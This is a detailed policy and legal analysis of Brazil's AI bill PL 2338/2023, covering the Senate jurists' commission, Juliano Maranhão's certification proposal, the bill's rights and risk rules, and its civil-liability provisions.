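# Juliano Maranhão and Brazil's AI bill: the Senate jurists' commission and PL 2338/2023

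## The commission of jurists and Maranhão's part in it

Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence. The main proposal for one is PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or bill). The Senate passed it in December 2024, and the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, was still considering it in late 2026. The bill's first version came from a commission of eighteen legal specialists that the Senate set up in 2022, usually called by its Portuguese abbreviation, CJSUBIA. Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, was a member and later criticised the commission's text before the Senate.

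Maranhão is also a director of Lawgorithm and Legal Grounds, two institutes that work on law and digital technology, and is active in the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law. In Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the minutes of the meeting that approved the draft, he recalls giving talks on AI in the 1990s at events where Danilo Doneda, a pioneer of Brazilian data-protection law and a fellow commission member, spoke on personal data. He says organisers put them both at the end, when people were already going home.

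Maranhão himself has told senators that his institute, Legal Grounds, runs a forum on responsible AI that brings together industry and public bodies. Through the forum, he has ties to companies that the bill would regulate. Those ties are relevant when weighing his opinions on the bill, but they are not evidence that the companies shaped his views.

### Why the Senate wanted a new text

The Chamber had already passed an AI bill when the jurists began work. That bill, PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, was short and consisted largely of general principles. Two bills by senators covered similar ground: PL 5051/2019, by Styvenson Valentim, and PL 872/2021, by Veneziano Vital do Rêgo. On 17 February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created the advisory commission to help prepare a *substitutivo*, a single text to replace all three. The jurists could propose articles, but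 only senators could introduce, amend or vote on them.

Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the minutes of the opening meeting on 30 March, gives some of the reasons for starting again. Pacheco, in a message delivered by Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of the three bills, raised questions such as who is legally responsible for an event caused by an AI system, and how to counter racist effects in facial recognition. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the commission's chair, thought that the Chamber's bill had more or less settled whether Brazil should regulate AI, but not how far the law should rest on principles. He pointed to the European Union's draft rules, which placed heavier duties on riskier uses, but warned that it was hazardous to answer questions nobody had yet asked about a young technology.

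Some experts who testified that spring were blunter about principles. In Senado Federal's *Reunião 12/05/2022* (2022), Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation, argued that declarations of principle cannot protect people without rules to put them into practice. She cited a study by the research centre InternetLab of Brazil's emergency payments during the pandemic. An algorithm decided who received the money, with no human review or administrative appeal, and refused applicants overloaded the courts. Tarcízio Silva, a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation, objected to an article on the neutrality of technology in the text then before the Senate, arguing that technology carries the values of the people and institutions that build it.

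Industry also wanted more detail, though of another kind, so the case for replacing PL 21/2020 did not come only from people who wanted a stricter law. Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records the testimony of Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, who spoke for P&D Brasil, an association of technology manufacturers. He asked for obligations that depend on what a system is for, and used another speaker's comparison between a driverless vehicle sowing seed on a farm and a driverless car in city traffic. He worried that heavy duties on low-risk factory uses would make them uneconomic. He also wanted the statute itself to specify which body would supervise AI.

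Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was responsible for assembling the text as the commission's rapporteur. When she presented it in December, she called the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, a pioneering initiative, credited it with adopting internationally recognised principles, and said the commission had tried to build on it.

### How the commission worked

Cueva is a justice of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law below the constitution. The other members came from universities, law firms and public service. Miriam Wimmer, for example, worked at the national data-protection authority. All served as jurists, and the commission relied on its hearings for expertise in engineering and social science.

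The commission originally had 120 days, and on 14 July it received another 120, as Cueva recounts in Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the minutes of the session at which the commission handed over its report. It first held four days of public hearings, on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May, with twelve panels and more than 50 experts. It also received 102 written submissions from companies, government bodies, academics, civil-society groups and individuals. A seminar on 9 and 10 June then covered proposals from other countries.

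Drafting ran through five subgroups, which the members set up on 18 May after reviewing the hearings. They covered:

- concepts, foundations and principles;
- rights and governance rules;
- risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment;
- measures to encourage innovation;
- supervision and enforcement.

Each subgroup studied its subject and proposed chapters for the draft. The coordinators were Doneda, Wimmer, Clara Iglesias Keller, Bruno Bioni and Mariana Valente. Mendes and the full commission then combined the chapters into a draft of just over 40 articles, with rights for people affected by AI systems, duties that increase with risk, and governance rules for the firms involved. The accompanying report was more than 900 pages long.

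The commission approved the report on 1 December 2022, in a meeting that lasted less than fifty minutes. Cueva invited comments before the vote, and nobody offered any. Afterwards Mendes told the meeting that the members had agreed on the text unanimously, which she had not expected at the start.

### What the record shows of Maranhão's part

At the first meeting, Maranhão said that efforts to regulate a technology usually start from its dangers, but that AI also brought benefits in industry, health, education and environmental work. He therefore asked colleagues to consider incentives as well as safeguards: public and private investment, better channelling of funds, and less bureaucracy. He also called the subject interdisciplinary and wanted to hear from computer scientists, engineers, social scientists and the industries that use AI. According to the Senado Federal minutes, several others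 also spoke of balancing benefits and risks, but Maranhão was unusually specific about investment.

On 12 May he moderated Panel 8, on how to design trustworthy AI. The programme listed security, accuracy, transparency, traceability and monitoring. In his introduction he called the relevant measures "sociotechnical", meaning that they apply to the organisation and the people who build and run the software as well as to the software itself. Accuracy, for instance, means reducing false positives and false negatives, and traceability means documenting developers' decisions. He wanted the speakers to identify the most important measures and suggest how a law could get developers and users to commit to them.

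Diogo Cortiz, a researcher at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, doubted that general rules could do much. He described AI as a field of knowledge whose products differ in their techniques, their risks and the metrics they need, so regulation should start from particular applications. Maranhão, who was moderating, pressed him on whether this made general standards unworkable. He named two from the International Organization for Standardization, one on bias in AI and one on how organisations govern its use, and an ethics certification programme run by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The exchange shows that Maranhão knew the voluntary standards and thought them worth defending, or at least testing, but a moderator's question is weak evidence of his position on legislation.

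The same panel heard from Fernanda Viegas, who worked at Google and taught at Harvard, about a Google flight-search tool that predicted fares accurately but that users did not trust. A plain recommendation to buy today sounded to them like a sales pitch. The team then tried giving the full forecast, such as a 75% chance that the fare would rise by $17 within five days, but people found the figures confusing and stressful. The version that finally worked showed the current fare against the usual range for that route, next to its price history. The example suggests that a right to an explanation can increase disclosure without leaving people better informed.

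Other members moderated the panels closest to two of the bill's later controversies. Filipe Medon and Doneda moderated the panel on civil liability, according to Senado Federal's *Reunião 13/05/2022* (2022), while Valente and Victor Marcel Pinheiro moderated the one that covered innovation, copyright and data mining.

On 1 December, Mendes singled out Maranhão and six other colleagues for thanks for their very active part in the discussions, drafting and commentary. She thanked the five coordinators separately because they had done more work and had produced chapters of the draft. Maranhão was not a coordinator, and nobody at the two closing meetings mentioned which subgroup he had worked in. He can fairly be called a co-author of the draft, but these minutes don't show which articles, if any, he was responsible for.

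He spoke once more that day, after Mendes had described the text as unanimous, and did not contradict her. He pointed out the limits of what "we" had done. The draft dealt with relations among the suppliers, operators and users of AI systems and the people those systems affect. It left out the environment, employment, investment and public-private partnerships, which he expected to come up in later policy debates and perhaps later laws. According to the Senado Federal minutes, he presented this as a choice in line with international experience and best practice. However, the absence of investment rules later became one of his complaints about the bill.

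The unanimous vote is limited evidence of Maranhão's views, because a member who votes for a compromise may still dislike parts of it. Cueva remarked on 6 December that the members had voiced their opinions intensely in internal meetings and very little in public ones. Thiago Sombra, another member, described a group of very different people who had arrived at the text through much discussion and compromise, and Fabrício da Mota Alves called it an average position. Maranhão's later criticism is therefore compatible with his vote. The Senado Federal minutes and those of the previous meeting contain no evidence that he fought the draft at the time and lost, and if he raised objections, he did so in private.

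### From draft to bill, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Pacheco introduces the jurists' draft as PL 2338/2023 |
| August 2023 | The Senate agrees to create a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, made up of senators |
| 2023–2024 | The CTIA holds hearings and rewrites the jurists' text |
| 10 December 2024 | The Senate passes the rewritten bill |
| March 2025 | The bill goes to the Chamber of Deputies |

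The CTIA had several bills to examine together. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an opinion piece on a regional news site, lists PL 2338/2023 alongside the three earlier proposals that the jurists had hoped to replace. Senators controlled the text from this point on, and the version the Senate passed in 2024 differs from the one Maranhão and his colleagues approved in 2022.

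In the Chamber the bill went to a special committee. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) names Luísa Canziani as the committee's chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as its rapporteur, and provides for hearings, then a report, then debate and a vote. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation whose founding director is Bioni, studied the hearings, which ran from 20 May to 30 September 2025. The federal government proposed a companion bill on the supervisory system. The jurists had left that system partly open, since their draft called for the executive branch to designate the competent authority.

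On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that deputies were still working on the text and that Motta wanted talks with the Senate before going further. Ribeiro had not finished his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Because PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, any amendments the Chamber makes must go back there, and an agreement in advance lowers the risk that senators will undo them.

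By mid-July the vote had been postponed again, until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the Chamber was still discussing the bill, which now had 37 other proposals attached to it. News coverage through November reported no vote, so it appears that only the Senate had approved PL 2338/2023 by the start of December 2026.

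## The bill's rights and risk rules, and Maranhão's alternative

The original PL 2338/2023 keeps the jurists' structure of rights, risk classes and governance duties. CV-screening software, which the bill covers by name, is a useful example of how these parts fit together. If a software company sells employers a program that ranks job applications, the company is the supplier, each employer that uses the program is an operator, and the applicants are affected persons.

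### Rights

The bill as Pacheco introduced it in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (2023) gives affected persons six rights:

- to know in advance that they are dealing with an AI system;
- to an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction;
- to contest results that have legal effects or significantly affect their interests;
- to human participation in decisions, depending on the context and the state of the technology;
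- to non-discrimination and the correction of discriminatory bias;
- to privacy and the protection of their personal data.

According to the Senado Federal minutes of December 2022, Mendes told her colleagues that these rights would apply to anyone affected by a system, whatever its risk class. That is true of the list as a whole, but a person can contest a result or demand human review only when the result has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. This limit depends on the effects in each case rather than on the system's risk class.

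Under the bill, a job applicant would be entitled to know before she applied that software screens the applications, what it is meant to predict, what part people play in the decision and which categories of personal data it uses. If the employer turned her down, she could ask for an explanation, which would have to cover the main factors in the decision, the data used and their source, and how much the software contributed. The explanation would have to be free, in language she could follow, and provided within fifteen days, or thirty in a complex case.

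She could then correct an out-of-date entry, or challenge an inference that rested on a statistically unreliable method or took too little account of her as an individual. If a program treated a gap in employment as a sign of unreliability, she might be able to challenge it on either ground. She could also ask for human review. An employer could refuse only by proving that such a review was impossible, and would then have to find another effective way to reconsider the case. The original bill also requires a human to make the final decision when that decision is hard to reverse or could endanger life or physical safety.

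The ban on discrimination also covers indirect forms. If the program put black applicants at a disadvantage by favouring certain postcodes, the employer would need a reasonable and legitimate aim, even if race was not an input. At a hearing on 17 October 2023, transcribed in Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), Mendes gave the example of Amazon, where a recruitment system discriminated by gender because the company had hired mostly men for certain jobs.

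### Risk classes

Before a system goes on sale or into service, its supplier must assess how risky it is. Mendes called this simple, because the supplier only has to check whether the system is on the high-risk list. The list includes recruitment and the screening and evaluation of candidates, so the supplier of the CV program would know at once that its system is high-risk. A supplier that decides its system is not high-risk must keep a record of the assessment. The authority can reclassify the system later, and can penalise a supplier whose assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

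The bill would ban three uses of AI as excessive risks: subliminal techniques that lead people to harm their own health or safety, systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people to the same end, and illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public bodies. The police could use continuous biometric identification in public spaces, such as live facial recognition, only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it, and only to pursue crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, to look for victims or missing people, or to respond to a crime in progress.

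The bill classifies fourteen purposes as high-risk. Besides employment, they include education, critical infrastructure, access to essential services, credit scoring, health care, the administration of justice, biometric identification, several kinds of police work, and border control. Mendes said the list was not merely illustrative, so that firms would know which uses counted as high-risk.

The authority can add uses to the list, though. Any one of nine criteria can justify an addition, and some are very broad. One is met if a system could negatively affect the exercise of rights or the use of a service. The authority must first consult the relevant sector regulator and the public and analyse the regulatory impact. The bill has no equivalent criteria for removing a use. Bioni, defending the draft in October 2023, saw the power to reclassify as protection against a rigid law, and said that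 companies, civil society and academics would all take part.

### Duties, supervision and penalties

Duties that apply to every system include transparency about the use of AI, data management to limit bias, and information security. For a high-risk system like the CV program, the supplier and the employers would also have to document how it works and the choices behind its design, keep automatic logs, test it for accuracy and robustness, and check the data for gaps and distortions. The people supervising it would have to understand its limits, know that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily, and be able to overrule it or switch it off.

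The most burdensome addition is the algorithmic impact assessment, a structured study of the harm a system might do and how the firm will reduce it. Its four stages are preparation, risk identification, mitigation and monitoring. For the CV program, the assessors would estimate how many applicants it could harm and how badly, test for discriminatory results, and justify any remaining risk. They must be functionally independent, but they can be the supplier's own staff unless the authority requires outsiders. Firms must update the assessment throughout the system's life. The authority receives a copy, and the conclusions go into a public database, except for trade secrets. If a system could have irreversible effects, the assessors must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence.

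A government agency that used the same program would also have to hold a public consultation and hearing beforehand. It would have to stop using the program if it could not eliminate or substantially reduce the risks that the assessment had identified.

The authority would coordinate with existing sector regulators. A job applicant could petition the authority after an employer failed to resolve her complaint, or she could go to court, alone or through a collective action. Penalties would range from a warning to permanent suspension of the system. A company could be fined up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable for damage.

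At the October hearing, Bioni compared CV screening with a simple chatbot and pointed out that both could use the same technology, sometimes trained in the same way. If a chatbot told visitors to the employer's website when the office was open, its supplier would still have to carry out and file a preliminary assessment, and visitors would be entitled to know they were dealing with a machine. But nobody would have to write an impact assessment, and an answer about opening hours would rarely affect anyone enough to trigger the right to contest it.

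If the employer started using the chatbot to question and reject applicants, that use would be high-risk. The original bill handles this change awkwardly because it assigns the preliminary assessment to the supplier, even though the employer decides on the new use.

### Maranhão's objection

In *Estado, Direito e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, the slides for a talk at a Senate seminar, Maranhão (2024) called PL 2338/2023 a "traditional model" of regulation. He meant that the state imposes risk-management rules from outside, across all sectors and under threat of sanction. It does so in the name of a list of individual rights that "affected persons" hold against suppliers and operators. This description is fair, since every element is in the text he had helped to write. The dispute is over whether these elements make a good law.

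He linked the model to three "vices" inherited from the modern state, all assumptions about what makes conduct compulsory. He gave a counterexample for each but explained little, so readers have to infer some of his reasoning.

Maranhão listed sources of binding rules other than state intervention: forms of contract from international markets, national and global certification schemes, international bodies, and the terms of use of digital platforms. This implies that a supplier who needs a certificate to win customers will follow the certifier's rules whether or not a statute requires it.

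**The imposition of normative expectations** means relying on rules about what people ought to do. Here he cited two Supreme Court cases on whether judges may order the blocking of WhatsApp. His point was probably that a legal command achieves little when a technology's design prevents compliance, since WhatsApp argued that encryption left it unable to hand over users' messages.

Maranhão's example of compulsion in the name of individual rights was copyright. His slide cites his own article in JOTA, a legal news outlet, about the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, and quotes a line about independent journalism being vital to democracy. He seems to have doubted that a private right is a good tool for protecting a public good such as journalism. The slides do not apply this argument to hiring, but there it would be that one applicant's right to an explanation does little about a program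 that treats thousands of people badly. The original bill partly addresses this problem, because impact assessments and collective lawsuits do not depend on one person's complaint.

Maranhão then asked how Brazil means to enter the AI market and how to generate commitment to responsible risk management. For the first, he proposed rules to encourage investment. For the second, he proposed private, voluntary certification that the state would validate, with a seal for responsible AI. The idea fits his interests on the commission, where he had pressed a sceptical witness about international standards and an ethics certification programme.

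He labelled the proposal an alternative "or preparatory regulation", which leaves it unclear whether certification should replace the bill's duties or come before them. At a hearing on 2 July 2024, he told senators that regulating AI was not only a matter of restrictions and governance mechanisms (transcript in Senado Federal, *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). The "not only" suggests that he accepted some compulsory governance and did not mean the slides as a call for no binding rules at all.

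### Who would want the seal?

Certification works best where buyers ask for it. A bank or multinational choosing CV software might insist on the seal to protect its reputation. Small employers buying on price probably would not, and a supplier whose program did badly in bias tests would have good reason not to seek certification. Governments can change those incentives, for example by favouring certified products when they buy software. The slides mention no such incentive, and they do not specify who could certify products or what state validation would involve. The proposal's value depends largely on those details.

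A purely voluntary scheme would give an applicant rejected by an uncertified employer no right to an explanation or a human review. She would have to rely on general law, of which there is a fair amount. Legal 500's *Brazil Is Not Waiting for an AI Act* (2026) describes Brazil as having "an artificial intelligence legal order" despite having no general AI statute. At the July 2024 hearing, Jean Paul Neumann, who spoke for the software industry association Assespro, named the Civil Code, the consumer code and the data-protection law among the rules that already reduce the risks. The data-protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions, but only those based solely on automated processing. An employer could argue that the law no longer applied once a recruiter had approved the program's ranking.

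Certification has one advantage over the original bill, because an independent certifier would provide an outside check. The bill lets suppliers classify their own systems and, unless the authority rules otherwise, assess their own impact. But a country can combine certification with compulsory duties, and the jurists had already left room for that. Their text lets firms write codes of good practice, which the authority may approve and must consider when setting penalties. It also makes the authority responsible for issuing procedures for certifying high-risk systems. If Maranhão wanted a seal instead of compulsory duties, he needed to show why it would work better without them, and the slides contain no such argument.

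### The replies

The other jurists gave their best answers in October 2023, before the slides. They were responding mainly to people who preferred a short law of principles, but much of what they said is also relevant to certification.

Mendes argued that the bill combined a rights-based model with a risk-based one, so that a spam filter would face lighter rules than facial recognition that could put someone in prison. She cited a survey by Pablo Nunes in which 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil were black. Police use of facial recognition is hard for any voluntary scheme to address, because the police choose the software and the person they arrest cannot choose a certified product instead.

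Bioni argued that a principle such as non-discrimination achieves nothing without procedures to apply it, such as explanations and impact assessments. This argument is stronger against a law containing only principles than against Maranhão's alternative, since a certifier also needs detailed procedures. Unlike certification, the bill would let job applicants enforce these procedures against every employer, including those that never sought a certificate.

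Sombra disputed that the bill imposed rules from outside. He called it co-regulation because it left companies to judge their own systems through the impact assessment and to develop the technical side. Maranhão's label does understate how much the bill leaves to firms, but the self-assessment is not voluntary, since companies must follow the authority's criteria under threat of a fine.

At the hearing in July 2024, participants debated whether voluntary rules work and what burdens compulsory ones impose. Marcos Ferrari of Conexis, which represents telecoms operators, said his industry could produce a self-regulatory code in about four months, while some agency regulations took more than two years. That speed is an advantage when the technology changes quickly. But Ferrari also stressed that telecoms is already heavily regulated. An agency can impose its own rules alongside the industry's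 codes, and suppliers of CV software have no equivalent regulator.

Paula Guedes, who spoke for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, said that private codes were no longer enough to prevent harm. Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil had some evidence on this from her organisation's 2020 survey of AI tools in Brazilian public bodies. Nobody had considered possible bias for 56% of the tools, and 47% had no measure of effectiveness. The survey is old and covers government rather than companies, but it shows that some institutions don't check for these problems when no law requires it.

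Guedes also disputed that the bill would burden the whole industry. According to a European Commission study she cited, only 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and extra regulatory costs would be close to zero in sectors that already had similar obligations and 5% to 10% elsewhere. These are forecasts for Europe, and Brazil's high-risk list is different, so they are at best a rough guide to PL 2338/2023.

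Neumann feared that governance could cost far more than the AI project itself in some cases, but he gave no figures. Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, explained that costs might mount because impact assessment is continuous and some systems have new versions every day. Neither side had a good estimate for Brazil, which weakens any confident claim that the burden would be heavy or light.

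### What the Senate changed

The CTIA kept the basic design but also scheduled a hearing on the case for voluntary rules, as shown in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024), the agenda for 4 September 2024. According to Guedes, the committee's June 2024 draft added a complete ban on autonomous weapons and specific duties for general-purpose and generative AI. It also dropped credit scoring from the high-risk list. She wanted senators to reverse that change, and she objected to the exceptions that still let the police use live biometric identification.

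The version the Senate passed in December 2024 narrowed the rights. Everyone affected by a system keeps the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination, but only people affected by high-risk systems can demand an explanation, contest a result or obtain human review. Recruitment stayed on the high-risk list, so the job applicant keeps all of these rights, while the visitor asking a chatbot about opening hours loses the right to an explanation. Vilela reported for the news site Bsb Capital that this version bans weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, as well as systems that predict crimes.

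The Senate also made supervision more definite by putting the national data-protection authority, the ANPD, in charge of coordinating a new system of regulators, the SIA. Some senators thought this gave the ANPD too much power. Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus proposed deleting provisions that let it regulate any activity without a sector regulator, according to the Senado Federal's report on the amendments. The question was still being debated in November 2025, when Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota tecnica Sistema nacional de governanca e regulacao de IA* (2025) examined the ANPD's role as "residual regulator". This role matters for CV screening because recruitment has no dedicated agency, so the ANPD would probably have to supervise it.

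Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) defended the Senate's version against the charge that regulation kills innovation, arguing that its purpose was to encourage responsible innovation. Certification survived in some form. Slides from a September 2025 presentation to the special committee, which the Câmara dos Deputados published, list an article on accreditation and certification in the text then before deputies, and another that requires identifiers in AI-generated content. The bill therefore includes part of what Maranhão wanted, but as an addition to compulsory duties.

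In early 2026, CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, asked the Chamber to leave enough time between the rapporteur's new text and the final vote.

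## Liability for damage caused by AI

A person who sues for compensation normally has to prove that she suffered damage, that the defendant caused it and that the defendant was at fault, for example through carelessness. AI makes fault and causation harder to prove. If a hospital's diagnostic program misses a tumour, the patient cannot see how the program reached its answer, and its developers may not know either. One company may have built the model, another may have adapted it to read scans, and the hospital may have skipped an update, so each can blame the others.

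Many victims in Brazil can already rely on strict liability, which requires them to prove damage and causation but not fault. The consumer code applies this rule to defective products and services, and the constitution applies it to the state. Article 927 of the Civil Code extends it to activities that by their nature create risks for other people's rights. The jurists had to decide whether AI also needed its own rules.

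### The fault rule and the open letter

PL 21/2020 would have directed public authorities to base liability rules for AI on fault unless another law provided otherwise, according to the clause quoted in Rosa (2022), *Inteligência artificial e responsabilidade civil no Brasil*. Those rules would also have had to consider each firm's actual part in the damage and how it could show reasonable efforts to follow international standards and good market practice.

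A group of jurists criticized the clause in an open letter to the Senate on 27 October 2021. *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados por sistemas de inteligência artificial* (Gastaldo, 2025) reports their warning that victims would find fault practically impossible to prove, so nobody in the chain of development would be held liable for the damage. On 22 February 2022, five days after Pacheco created the commission, another group argued against strict liability on the legal news site Consultor Jurídico, saying it would discourage companies from investing in AI and using it. Neither Gastaldo nor Rosa names the signatories, so it is unclear whether Maranhão signed either text.

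### What the commission heard in May 2022

On 13 May 2022, the four civil liability specialists who spoke on the commission's liability panel rejected the fault rule (Senado Federal, *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, pointed out that under that rule victims would have to find careless conduct behind a system whose workings they could not inspect.

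All four also advised the commission to leave liability out of the bill. Anderson Schreiber, of the State University of Rio de Janeiro, compared a single liability regime for AI to a single regime for every medical technique. He said that liability rules would be useful only if they were very specific, and that such specific rules would dominate the bill. Mulholland said that Brazil already had mature rules in the consumer code, the constitution and the Civil Code. She found the European idea of grading liability by risk interesting but premature for Brazil.

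Gisela Sampaio, a lawyer and professor, compared a fully driverless car with an app that recommends treatments to a doctor. If she had to choose one regime for the companies behind both, she would choose strict liability, but the rules for users would probably differ. Brazilian courts already hold car owners strictly liable when someone they lend the car to drives it carelessly, so they would probably treat the owner of a driverless car the same way. The doctor would probably be liable only if at fault, because the consumer code makes an exception for independent professionals. Sampaio also warned that specialised statutes often get liability wrong, because experts in a sector are not necessarily experts in liability.

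Nelson Rosenvald, of the Brazilian Institute for Civil Liability Studies, was more open to new rules. He thought a list of high-risk activities could accompany Article 927 and limit judges' discretion, if the authorities could change it as technology developed. He also saw fault and strict liability as points on a continuum, with presumed fault between them. After the panel, Fernandes emailed the commission an article, *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva* (2022), in which he likewise called the choice between fault and strict liability a mistaken dichotomy.

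Medon, the moderator, asked whether strict liability necessarily discourages innovation. Mulholland replied that people had predicted the same of the consumer code in 1990, and that industry had continued to develop. She added that strict liability still leaves defendants some defences. Her example shows that innovation can survive strict liability, but not whether a less strict rule would have led to more of it.

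Keller asked how victims could prove damage from opaque systems. Mulholland and Sampaio thought causation would be harder to prove than damage. Rosenvald recommended collective lawsuits, citing a case in which Rio prosecutors had sued a company for setting prices and blocking customers by location. The company's trade secrets hindered transparency in that case, and he thought a collective action could overcome such obstacles better than individual claims.

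Maranhão did not speak during the panel, and Medon did not mention him when listing members who had joined online. He made no argument about liability in his statements to senators in October 2023 and July 2024, and no clear published position of his on the subject has been found.

### The original bill's two regimes

The commission went against the panel's advice and wrote a liability chapter, which Pacheco included in the original PL 2338/2023. It requires suppliers and operators to compensate in full for the damage they cause, however autonomous the system. This includes financial and non-financial damage, to individuals or to groups. What the victim has to prove depends on the system's risk class:

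- For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, suppliers and operators are strictly liable, each to the extent of its part in the damage.
- For all other systems, the court presumes that whoever caused the damage was at fault, and the burden of proof shifts in the victim's favour.

A supplier or operator can avoid liability by proving that it did not put the system into circulation, use it or benefit from it. It can also avoid liability by proving that the victim, a third party or an external chance event alone caused the damage. Brazilian lawyers distinguish external events from events that are ordinary business risks, so a company probably could not avoid liability by citing an unexplained error in its own model. In consumer cases, the consumer code continues to apply alongside the bill.

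Suppose the hospital's program misses the tumour and the patient starts treatment eight months late. Medical diagnosis is on the high-risk list, so she does not need to show that anyone was careless, but she does have to show that the program's error delayed her treatment and that the delay made her condition worse. The software company cannot avoid liability by proving that it tested the program thoroughly. But if it could show from the logs that the program had flagged the tumour and a radiologist had dismissed the warning, it could argue that the radiologist alone caused the damage.

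Suppose an exporter loses a contract because an ordinary translation program got a delivery date wrong. Because translation is not on the high-risk list, the exporter would have to show the loss, and probably its link to the error, but the court would presume that the supplier was at fault. The supplier could rebut this by showing that it had tested the program, fixed known faults and told users to check important documents. Under the fault rule in PL 21/2020, the exporter would have had to find evidence of carelessness inside the supplier's business.

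A certificate of the kind Maranhão later proposed could help the translation company as evidence of care, but it would not give the diagnostic company a defence. Rosenvald had argued at the panel that judges could still reward precautions under strict liability by treating exceptionally diligent firms differently, but the bill has no such provision.

One of the chapter's three weaknesses is its treatment of causation, which the panel had identified as the main difficulty. The bill expressly shifts the burden of proof only for lower-risk systems. If that shift covers causation as well as fault, the exporter gets help proving causation that the cancer patient does not. If it covers only fault, neither gets that help.

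The bill is also unclear about doctors' liability. Under the bill, an independent radiologist who used the program professionally would be an operator and therefore strictly liable. The consumer code, however, makes independent professionals liable only if they are at fault. The bill keeps both rules without stating which prevails. Sampaio had warned about this kind of mistake.

The bill also limits each firm's strict liability to its part in the damage. Rosenvald had favoured strict liability partly because a victim could claim the whole amount from any of the firms involved and leave them to settle fault among themselves. Under the bill's wording, a victim outside a consumer relationship might have to work out each firm's share, which is difficult when she cannot see how they built the system.

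### The return to the existing codes

The Senate replaced both regimes with references to existing law. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, quotes the new articles, under which the consumer code governs consumer cases and the Civil Code and special legislation govern other cases. When judges decide which regime applies, they must consider the system's autonomy and risk, and whether the law already has a regime for that kind of defendant.

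The Senate's version adds that the judge must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position to prove her case, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. The provision refers to the requirements of liability in general, so it appears to cover causation as well as fault. The Senate's version also keeps firms liable for damage they cause in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which they may test products under relaxed rules.

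| | Original bill: high or excessive risk | Original bill: other systems | Senate's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | Victim need not prove it | Defendant must disprove it | Depends on which existing law applies |
| **Causation** | Victim must prove it | Unclear whether the shifted burden covers it | Victim must prove it unless the judge reverses the burden |
| **Several firms** | Each pays for its part in the damage | No specific rule | General rules of existing law |

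Mulholland argues that this version is mostly redundant, since the codes would apply anyway. She expects judges to develop standards case by case, with inconsistent results. She also thinks the original chapter gave companies a reason to assess and document risks before anyone was hurt, because greater risk meant stricter liability. In her view, the change serves companies that oppose stricter rules. But she infers this from who benefits and gives no evidence of who pressed for the change.

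Her criticism is a marked change from 2022, when she recommended relying on existing law. She was then discussing a bill of general principles and thought the debate immature. PL 2338/2023 has its own risk classes, which strengthens the case for linking liability to them.

Mulholland illustrates the problem with a decision by the São Paulo state court in October 2024. A professional announcer alleged that an association of shopkeepers had used his voice without permission in an advertisement made with Microsoft's Azure software. The first judge dismissed the claim because AI had generated the voice. The appeal court held that using a commercial AI tool did not remove the user's duty of care, and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. Mulholland takes the case as proof that judges are having to fill a gap in the law. The case could equally show that judges can reach a sensible result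 without a special statute.

Her other main example is a lawsuit that a teenager's parents filed against OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. She asks how far text that a system generates from probabilities can count as the cause of a person's own act. She proposes presuming causation in some cases. The victim would have to prove the damage and show that the defendant had created a risk of that kind of damage, but would not have to reconstruct what happened inside the system. The jurists' chapter contained no such presumption, so restoring the chapter would not solve this problem. General-purpose chatbots were also not on the jurists' high-risk list. Unless the supplier had indicated a listed use or the authority had added chatbots, a family in Brazil would have had to rely on the consumer code for strict liability.

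The strongest argument for the Senate's version is that existing law already covers most serious accidents. Gastaldo, a state attorney in São Paulo, applied that law to several examples. If police arrest the wrong person because of a facial-recognition error, the state is strictly liable. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the consumer code treats the pedestrian as a consumer, so she can claim against the manufacturer without proving fault. He argues that a machine's autonomy does not change this, because a person or organisation always developed the machine or put it to use.

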